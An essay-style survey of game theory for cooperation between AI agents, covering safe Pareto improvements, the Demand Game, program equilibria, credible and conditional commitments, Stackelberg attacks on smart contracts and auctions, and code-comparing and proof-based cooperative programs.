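# Commitment, Source-Code Transparency and Shared Randomness in Cooperation Between AI Agents

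## Safe Pareto improvements and what they ask of agents

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents play a game that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, no matter how they would have played the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who leave a strategic decision to a representative, which may be a commission, a hired negotiator or software. SPIs are usually applied to conflict, where two sides bargain as they would have anyway but arrange beforehand that a breakdown will do less damage.

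To carry this out, players need abilities that ordinary game theory does not give them. They must be able to make commitments before the game begins, show those commitments to one another, and base their actions on what the others show. Some versions also need a random draw that everybody accepts. People can partly do this through contracts, courts and reputations. Software might do it more fully, since one program can take another program's code as input, and much of the recent work focuses on AI systems. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes hypothetical AIs that deploy subagents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit.

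### Actions, payoffs and equilibrium

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. An outcome is the combination of actions the players choose, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In the simplest case, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

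| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 against 2 if the other cooperates, 0 against −1 if the other defects). In game theory terms, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. So both players defect and get 0. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing their own action alone.

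Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2, to mutual defection. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves no player worse off. A Pareto improvement is strict if at least one player gains, as both do here. An outcome is efficient if no strict Pareto improvement on it exists.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, assuming the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the harshest thing the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. This matters for agreements because the worst punishment for cheating is being held to the minimax payoff.

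In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone can predict what would happen without an agreement, so everyone can see that a binding agreement to cooperate would be better. In many other conflicts, nobody can make that prediction.

### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the Demand Game, is unpredictable. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, are separated by a sparsely populated desert where geologists have just found oil. Each country can either demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army in either case.

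| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Armed, demand | Armed, refrain | Unarmed, demand | Unarmed, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army risks invasion by an armed neighbour, with payoffs of −5 for the victim and 5 for the invader. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so in ordinary play only the upper left quarter of the table matters. That quarter has two equilibria, in each of which one country takes the desert and the other yields. Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it takes the desert, but if both try to take it, they fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each.

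The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each side demands with probability 1/4, and one might argue that the players should choose it because the game itself is symmetric. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that in many games no equilibrium stands out.

The two parliaments appoint commissions, led by Alice and Bob, to handle the problem, and trust their judgement more than their own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to make whatever demands are best for its country. The parliaments do not know what Alice and Bob will do with that instruction, and war is one possible result.

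The safe Pareto improvement is a different pair of instructions. Each parliament tells its commission to choose only between the two unarmed actions, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, the value of war. The instruction could take the form of a pay scheme that rewards Alice and Bob according to those numbers. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Alice and Bob then face a copy of the old game:

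| Default outcome | Real payoffs | Payoffs the commissions pursue in the copy | Real payoffs in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The scheme fails without the false value of −3. Suppose the parliaments banned armies but left the true payoffs in place. An unarmed demand would beat unarmed restraint whatever the other side did (1 against 0, or 2 against 1), so Alice and Bob would both demand, and each country would get 1. That is much better than war, but it is worse for Aliceland if Bob would otherwise have backed down, because Aliceland would then have got 2. Valuing the clash of demands at −3 restores each commission's original reason to yield and so preserves the balance between them.

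### Why the copy should go the way of the original

The argument requires Alice and Bob to play the copy as they would have played the original, which follows from two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, and that deleting such actions does not change how they play. The second is that representatives play isomorphic games in corresponding ways. Games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale of each player's payoffs (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant). Once the dominated actions are deleted, the Demand Game and its copy differ only in the names of their actions.

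The argument for the second assumption is that renaming preserves the strategic structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that both games have the same equilibria and dominance relations, so a player has the same reasons to choose an action and to expect one from the other player. If Alice's reasoning leads her to make a demand in the original game, the same reasoning leads her to make one in the copy.

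To show that such representatives could exist, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two who each own a book. The book has one page for every type of game without dominated actions, and each page recommends an action. Given a game, a representative removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows its recommendation. Alice's book and Bob's may differ, and together their recommendations may lead to war. The parliaments only need to be confident that each representative will use the same page for any two games that reduce to the same type, not that the books give good advice.

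Real negotiators may play a game differently when its labels change. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often settle on an outcome because its label or context makes it stand out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context belongs in the description of the game and would have to be translated along with the actions. That seems right, but it narrows the guarantee. A commission that bargains more boldly when no soldiers are present is not playing a copy of the original game, whatever its pay scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly.

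### Safe, as against better on average

A more familiar remedy would be to estimate what the default is worth to each country and agree on something better. If Alice and Bob were certain to play the equilibrium in which each demands with probability 1/4, war would break out one time in sixteen and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75. Both countries would then prefer an agreement that Alice and Bob refrain from demanding, which is worth 1 to each.

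The parliaments may be unable to estimate the default's value or agree on it. They delegated because they could not judge the game well, and they may have no probabilities to offer, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. Their probabilities may also conflict. Suppose each parliament is fairly confident that the other side will yield, and so values the default at 1.5. No outcome in the table gives the two countries more than 2 points in total, so no outcome or lottery over outcomes can give both 1.5. Even parliaments that privately agree have a motive to pretend otherwise, since a country that claims to expect victory can hold out for more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give all of these as reasons why players who can make a joint binding agreement may still fail to find one.

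The copy of the Demand Game avoids the estimate. It compares each default outcome with its own counterpart, row by row, and in no row does either country lose. An optimistic parliament and a gloomy one can both sign, and neither has to reveal what it expects. (With demands at probability 1/4, the copy would raise each country's expectation from 0.75 to 1, but nobody has to know that.)

The formal definition says the same thing in general terms. Let Γ be the game that the original players face. Let Γˢ be a game in which each representative may use only some of the original actions, and may pursue different payoffs. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in Γ, which the original players treat as uncertain, and **u** for the payoffs of the original players. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

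**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality holds for every player. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, at least one player has a positive probability of getting more. The real payoffs appear on both sides of the inequality; the invented ones matter only through their effect on Π. The copy of the Demand Game is a strict SPI provided that war had some chance of happening. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, forbidding both representatives to defect is an SPI as well, though a dull one, since it just moves both players from a certain 0 to a certain 2.

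*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) later loosened the definition of an SPI to include any transformation of the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off for every set of strategies they might have started from, and better off for some sets. Representatives and invented payoffs no longer have a special role in this definition.

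Under either definition, an SPI is "safe" relative to what the players would otherwise have done, but it is not necessarily the best instruction available. DiGiovanni, restating a worry of Oesterheld's, notes that a game can be better for everyone than the default and still be worse for someone than a third game that nobody has proposed.

### Program games

A program game makes precise what it means for the parliaments to "give instructions". The players care about the outcome of an underlying game, called the base game. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The program takes the other players' programs as input and returns an action in the base game. If two players submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, their actions are *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁), and they receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. The usual theory allows only programs that are guaranteed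 to halt when run on one another.

A program game is a game whose actions are programs, and its Nash equilibria are called program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone to another program. Program equilibria can produce outcomes that are not equilibria of the base game, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The word "program" is meant broadly, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software, AI model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions.

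In this setting each parliament's instruction becomes a short program that checks whether the other program is the same. If it is, the commission plays the copy. Otherwise, the program sends the army and demands the desert. Bobbesia cannot gain by submitting something else. Its best reply to an armed demand is to arm and refrain, which gives it its minimax payoff of 0, and no outcome of the copy gives it less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that every SPI is the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as default play gives each player at least the minimax payoff.

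Researchers who use the model acknowledge that it is an idealisation. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's source code exactly, can verify whether it fits a given template, and are willing to take part in a program game. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since a deployed AI model may answer queries without exposing its weights.

### The abilities behind the example

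The instructions must be binding, meaning that the player, or the representative, cannot depart from them when it is time to act. Once Aliceland knows that Bobbesia has no army, it would do best to raise one and collect 5, since it can get at most 2 in the copy. An instruction that Aliceland could revoke at that point would therefore be worthless to Bobbesia.

The instructions also have to be visible, so that the other side can find out what they are before relying on them. This is a separate requirement from being binding. A parliament can publish its orders and change them by telephone the same night, and a company can publish one program and run another. DiGiovanni gives the opposite example, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. Both commitments are binding, and they produce a conflict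 that timely verification would have prevented.

How much visibility an agreement needs depends on what the players promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose breach shows up in the course of play, so that a court or a damaged reputation can enforce them. The Demand Game instruction to raise no army is such a promise, but the instruction to value a harmless quarrel at −3 is not, because nobody can observe which value a commission uses. A commission that secretly used the true value of 1 would demand every time, and a single unarmed demand would not reveal this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that for this part of the instruction, the other side needs a good deal of insight into how the representative makes its decisions.

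A conditional commitment makes one's action depend on what the other players have committed to. This ability is separate from making a commitment binding or public, since an order to send the army whatever happens can be both without being conditional. The Demand Game shows why the condition is necessary. If Aliceland disarmed its commission unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its troops, and the payoffs would be −5 for Aliceland and 5 for Bobbesia. In a program game, one program applies the condition by inspecting the other. An ordinary contract can achieve something similar by taking effect only when everyone has signed.

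The Demand Game as described so far involves no randomness, but other versions do. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider representatives who first announce their moves as mere tokens. The players then carry out the real outcome they had assigned to that pair of tokens. If both tokens are "demand", the assigned outcome could be a fair coin toss for the desert, worth 1 to each country on average instead of −3. Both countries must use the same coin, because if each tossed its own to decide whether to demand, both would demand a quarter of the time and go to war. So the players need shared randomness, a draw that all of them see and none of them can rig. Neither reading each other's code nor being bound by it provides this.

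They also need to abide by the result, which can be hard on the loser. In one example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a sea passage. A lottery replaces the default outcome, which is worth 5 to the first country and 0 to the second. The lottery gives them 8 and −1 with probability 2/3, and −1 and 8 with probability 1/3. On average they get 5 and 2, so neither is worse off in expectation. But one time in three, the first country gets −1 instead of a certain 5, and it then has a strong reason to dispute the draw.

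## Credible commitment in advance of a game

A player commits by removing some of its later options, or attaching a penalty to them, before the game begins. The commitment is credible if the other players have good reason to believe the player has done this. If Aliceland secretly orders its commission to demand the desert whatever happens, Bobbesia will bargain as it would have anyway, so Aliceland gains nothing and loses the option to back down.

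### The power to bind oneself

The modern analysis begins with Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so announcing a limit of $16,000 will not convince her. The buyer therefore makes a public and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this, so her best choice is to accept $16,000.

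The bet is weaker than it looks, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The negotiation is then between the seller and the third party. Schelling concludes that the bet holds to the extent that the third party is hard to reach, or that the buyer has bet with too many people for the seller to bring them all into the negotiation.

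Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could achieve together, assuming the players could make binding agreements. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling's questions about commitment with moving the field towards models in which timing and information matter.

A player can commit to an action, to a goal or to a way of making decisions. Schelling's buyer could send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, which fixes the action. He could also hand the matter to somebody with different incentives. A motorist's threat to sue over an accident is weak, but his insurance company's threat is strong, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. In the Demand Game, the order to raise no army fixes an action, and the instruction to value a clash at −3 fixes a goal. DiGiovanni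 also counts a change of decision theory, such as an AI's resolution to make all its future choices by updateless decision theory. (Roughly, that theory tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it is in.)

Outsiders can check a commitment to a fixed action fairly easily, but it suits only the circumstances its author foresaw. An agent with a fixed goal can adapt, but then outsiders need to know what the agent values and how it will pursue those values.

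### The advantage of moving first

The armed part of the Demand Game is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Aliceland visibly commits to demanding before Bobbesia acts, Bobbesia must choose between payoffs of −3 and 0, so it refrains and Aliceland gets 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each would have expected 0.75, so Aliceland's gain comes partly at Bobbesia's expense. In economics, a player who commits first and leaves the others to respond is called a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a market with one dominant firm.

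Bobbesia could make the same move. Schelling imagines a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only accept or reject it. But if the two sides bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer once signed, both can sign before receiving the other's letter and end up bound to incompatible positions. It helps a side to be known to be unable to receive letters, because the other side's letter then cannot deter it from making its own commitment.

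To extend the table, suppose each country must first choose, without seeing the other's choice, either to bind itself to demanding or to wait. A country that waits and then finds the other bound will refrain. If both wait, they play the symmetric equilibrium.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Bind | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 2 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This is again a game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each country binds itself with probability 5/17, or about 29 per cent. The overall chance of war is 2/17 (about 12 per cent), compared with 1/16 (about 6 per cent) if neither country could commit. Each country's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.53. Either country would benefit from being the only one able to commit, but both are worse off when both can commit and neither can see in time whether the other has done so.

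### Two demands for 60 per cent

DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. They are in the same position as Schelling's letter writers. If each could immediately verify the other's demand, the slower AI would see that the other had already demanded 60 per cent and would settle for 40.

DiGiovanni explains why AIs might leave out an escape clause, under which each would drop its demand on discovering that the other had made an incompatible one. Suppose the first AI's successor will demand 60 per cent but settle for 40 if there is a clash, and the second AI expects this. The second AI can then commit to demanding 60 per cent at no risk, so the clause that prevents conflict also lets the second AI exploit the first. If both AIs reason this way, both keep their demands unconditional and end up in conflict.

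An escape clause can still be useful, because settling for 40 per cent is better than fighting an opponent that will certainly hold firm. The choice between a firm demand and a revocable one is itself a game of Chicken. A more promising clause would respond to the other AI's whole rule rather than just its demand. The first AI could offer to settle for half if the second AI's commitment contains the same offer, and hold firm otherwise. The second AI would then gain nothing by locking in a high demand, if it learns of the offer before it commits.

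### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Unconditional commitments cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player binds itself to cooperate, the other defects and gets a payoff of 3. Promises of money also fail if each player makes them alone. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation mechanisms for language-model agents, cites a proof of this by the economists Jackson and Wilkie.

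Conditional commitments do better. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple whose payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can act in person or hire a lawyer, and each lawyer knows the other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or acts aggressively in person, meets aggression and gets 0. One who instead cooperates unconditionally in person gets −1. Neither spouse therefore gains by switching, although hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium.

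Conditional commitments can also be incompatible. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each advertisement must then name a definite price for every advertisement the rival might place. Under this rule, they prove a folk theorem: any two-player game has a set of commitments whose equilibria yield every attainable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the minimax payoff. Players can still choose to play the original game without committing.

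This result depends on the spouses choosing their lawyers independently, and on both lawyers being in place before either acts. Suppose instead that one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma publishes a rule first: "If you bind yourself to cooperate, I will cooperate with probability 0.34. Otherwise I will defect." The second player accepts, because accepting yields 0.02 on average and refusing yields 0. The first player gets an average of 2.66, which is more than the 2 that mutual cooperation would bring. The conditional commitment lets the first player take nearly all of the gain, and it also reduces the total payoff from the 4 of mutual cooperation to 2.68.

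The argument that commitment worsens conflict assumes that players can bind themselves before they see each other's commitments, or that one of them can commit first. The argument that conditional commitment solves this problem assumes that every rule is in place, and readable by the other players, before any rule takes effect. I see no general reason to expect AI systems built by competing organisations to meet this latter assumption unless someone arranges it, for example by having all sides submit their programs to a common server.

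### Stackelberg attacks

Some of the most detailed work on this problem concerns smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically once deployed on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, represent a game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's branches. The cut must leave the owner at least one move at every point and remove the same moves in situations that the owner cannot tell apart. A player who has the only contract becomes a Stackelberg leader. If two players have contracts, the one who deploys first can make their contract react to the other player's.

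Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate the danger of commitments with a game in which one player owns a coin and may give it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally the threat is empty and the owner keeps the coin. But if the second player can first deploy a contract that triggers annihilation unless the coin arrives, the owner hands it over. The paper calls a commitment that shifts a game's equilibrium in this way a Stackelberg attack, and calls a game resilient if no sequence of such commitments, in any order, changes its equilibrium payoffs. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) attributes the power of these attacks to the leader's ability to react to the follower's commitments.

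An escrow system meant to make trade safe can be vulnerable to a seller who commits first. In one design, a program holds the buyer's payment and a security deposit while the seller delivers a digital item. The buyer then accepts or disputes the item, and loses the deposit for disputing a genuine one. The seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer has committed to dispute it falsely. If the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20, a buyer who gives in still gains 20, while one who refuses gains nothing. In the model the seller does not profit from the lost deposit, so only a seller willing to hurt the buyer for its own sake has a reason to attack. Landis and Schwartzbach show that a second design, which sends disputes to an outside arbiter, resists the attack, partly because the arbiter sometimes errs and a false dispute could cost the seller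 money.

In auctions the leader has a simpler motive, which is to pay less. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers bidders who know each other's valuations and pay what they bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 6, 8 and 10, and two identical items are for sale. Ordinarily the two bidders with the highest valuations each bid just over 6. Now suppose the bidder with the highest valuation first commits to bid two cents if both others commit to bidding one cent, and just over 6 otherwise.

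| Valuation | Gain in the ordinary auction | Gain under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | about 3 |
| 8 | about 2 | about 4 |
| 10 | about 4 | about 10 |
| Seller's revenue | about 12 | almost 0 |

The two followers tie for the remaining item, and each prefers an even chance of getting it almost free to the ordinary auction. All three bidders gain at the seller's expense. The attack fails if the middle valuation is more than twice the lowest, because the middle bidder would then rather buy the item at the usual price. For large auctions with uniformly distributed valuations, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack is almost always possible when bidders outnumber items by less than 53 per cent. The result also covers the mechanism the Ethereum blockchain uses to choose which transactions to process. The result is theoretical, and real bidders know less about each other than the bidders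 in the model do.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect AI agents to compete for the leader's position if such systems are deployed. For instance, an agent might flood the network to block its rivals' commitments.

### What can bind a software agent

A deposit in escrow binds an agent by making a breach expensive. The agent can still breach and forfeit the deposit, so the deposit must exceed the most that a breach could bring. In the disarmed Demand Game, a country that secretly arms can gain as much as 5 (from 0 to 5), so a deposit of 4 would not always stop it. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work badly where rare opportunities are extremely profitable, and mention incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance between penalty and profit for $20 million. Whoever holds the deposit, or stands to receive it,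 can also release the agent from the commitment, as Schelling's third party could. Deposits also do not deter breaches that nobody can detect.

Smart contracts remove the holder's discretion. Once a contract is running, its author cannot change it unless the code reserves that power. The parties that assemble the ledger's blocks still have some influence, because they see pending commitments and decide their order. Sun and colleagues describe how such parties simulate other agents' transactions and insert their own just before or after them, at the other agents' expense. A contract can move funds and respond to messages on the ledger, but it cannot detect whether a parcel has arrived or an army has disarmed. It depends on outside reports for that, and agents may have reason to falsify them.

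Delegation can cover a much wider range of behaviour. DiGiovanni's AIs deploy subagents with fixed instructions that outsiders can audit, much as Schelling's buyer sends an agent with a fixed limit. The principal can undo the commitment if it can still reach the subagent, replace it or switch it off. Schelling's example works only because the board cannot meet in time to change the limit. The subagent's instructions also do not restrain the principal, which might send a second agent with different orders. The other side must also be able to check that the subagent is running the audited instructions.

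The parties to a legal contract can agree to cancel it, and a court can refuse to enforce it. The contract cannot cover anything a court cannot establish, such as the value a negotiator privately places on a clash. If an AI agent has no property or legal standing, the contract in practice binds the company or person behind it, who may not fully control what the agent does.

Reputation needs no outside enforcer, but an agent can sacrifice it whenever a single breach is worth more than its future dealings. Schelling notes that other people must also learn both what the agent promised and what it finally did, so a promise has no force if the settlement is secret. Software poses a further difficulty, because an agent that can easily take on new identities can escape a bad reputation. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical solution.

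### Contracts between learning agents

Two groups of researchers have tested whether artificial agents learn to use binding agreements when such agreements are available. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) worked with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions, and the contract takes effect if all the others accept.

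In the paper's two-player example, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3. The contract transfers 1.5 from any defector to the other player, so if only one player defects, both end up with −1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 rather than −1.5) or defects (−1.5 rather than −2). The paper proves that if a single agent proposes the contract, all agents can observe the state of the game, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the agents' total reward.

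The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five training runs for each set-up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes, while agents that trained separately or could only give each other gifts did not. Cleanup is a harder game in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and the contract rewards cleaning. Agents given ordinary training with contracts performed poorly in the larger groups. In another version of the training, agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. In the harder games, agents trained this way nearly always matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward.

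The proposer in the theorem, however, offers the others just enough to make them accept and keeps all the gain, as a Stackelberg leader would. If two or more agents may propose, the total is no longer guaranteed to be maximal. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest capping the transfers to make the outcome fairer, though this may reduce the total.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments to actions instead of payments. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they carry out the proposals. Otherwise, each acts freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, over ten runs, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to refuse when the other agent proposed to defect. In a public goods game, where each agent is tempted to benefit from the others' contributions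 without contributing, groups of two to ten agents agreed on joint proposals more than 99 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. No agreement about a single round could benefit both players, but agents that could commit several rounds ahead learned to take turns, so that each gained 1 every two rounds.

In the same study, agents using the payment contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues fell into mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the absence of hand-made rules about what a contract could contain. The contracts' earlier success therefore probably depended a good deal on their designers, who had fixed the form of each contract and left the agents to learn only the size of the payment. In both studies the environment enforced every agreement, so the agents never had to judge whether a promise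 was credible. Zhu and colleagues also limited agents to simple proposals of actions, because richer conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code and can refer to one another endlessly.

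## Conditioning on another program's code by comparison and by proof

When two players each promise to cooperate if the other does, their promises may not determine what either will do. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to matching the other's action. As Kalai and colleagues point out, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these commitments. Each action depends on the other, and neither has been chosen yet.

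The other program's code exists before the game begins, so a program can safely depend on it. The program could run that code, though two programs that run each other may never stop. It can also use the code without running it, either by comparing the code's text with another text or by looking for a proof of what the code will do.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The oldest design cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein treated the same setting in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz named the setting in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and traced the idea to John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues,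 2014) calls the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. CliqueBot can refer to its own text through quining, a standard technique for making a program reproduce its own code.

Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot. Player 1's payoff then depends on the program it submits as follows:

| Player 1 submits | Player 1's action | CliqueBot's action | Player 1's payoff |
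|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Another program that cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | −1 |
| Another program that defects | Defect | Defect | 0 |

Player 1 could get 3 only if CliqueBot cooperated with a different program, which it never does. Player 1's best choice is therefore CliqueBot. The same holds for player 2, so two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect form another, since neither player can gain by cooperating with a program that defects whatever its opponent does.

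### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended this to every finite game. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and the players draw their actions independently. If the players' mixed strategies give each player an expected payoff of at least that player's minimax payoff, some program equilibrium produces exactly those strategies.

To prove this, Tennenholtz gives every player the same program. Its text lists each player's chosen strategy and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it compares its own text with everyone else's. If all the texts match, it plays its player's chosen strategy. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. The program has access to the number of the player it acts for, so the same text can produce different actions. A player who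 switches programs alone gets at most the minimax payoff, and so gains nothing. The programs contain no loops, so they always halt.

With two players, a program equilibrium also cannot give anyone less than the minimax payoff. Each player can secure that amount by submitting a program that ignores its opponent and plays the safest mixed strategy.

The theorem covers bad bargains as well as good ones. For example, one player of the Prisoner's Dilemma might always cooperate while the other cooperates with probability 0.34. Both players get more than the minimax payoff, so a shared text that prescribes this lopsided bargain is also a program equilibrium. Comparing texts makes an agreement enforceable, but the players still have to choose which agreement to write down.

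### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers more payoffs, because it lets the players coordinate their random choices. They illustrate the difference with this game:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The good outcomes are those in which exactly one player fights. If the players draw independently, the best they can do while treating each other equally is to fight with probability 5/8 each. They then sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so each gets only 3.125 on average. A joint lottery between the two good outcomes would give each 5 on average.

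In the proof, each player submits a commitment device with three parts: a target (a probability for each outcome of the game), a number used in a joint lottery, and a fallback action. If the two targets are identical, the devices play the outcome drawn by the lottery. Otherwise each device plays its fallback action, which its owner drew from the strategy that holds the other player to the minimax payoff. A player who names a different target is therefore punished, much as a player who submits a different text is in Tennenholtz's construction.

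Like the shops' advertisements, each device responds to the other device rather than to the resulting action, which avoids the circularity of "I will if you will." The game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid this circularity in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy of reactions to reactions, but Kalai and colleagues note that his model found few applications, perhaps because of its complexity.

### One changed character

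CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with an added comment, which doesn't change what the program does. Each version defects against the other, so both players get 0 instead of 2. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

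Players who can talk beforehand could agree on a program text. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a buyer and seller who must pick the same contract from a large pile will probably fail without a conversation and succeed with one. But competing organisations may be unwilling to run identical programs. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable texts, but its author would have to work out in advance which programs would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could do this reasoning themselves.

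### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

The main proof-based design, which Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version with a limited search, called DUPOC for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues turn DUPOC into DupocBot.

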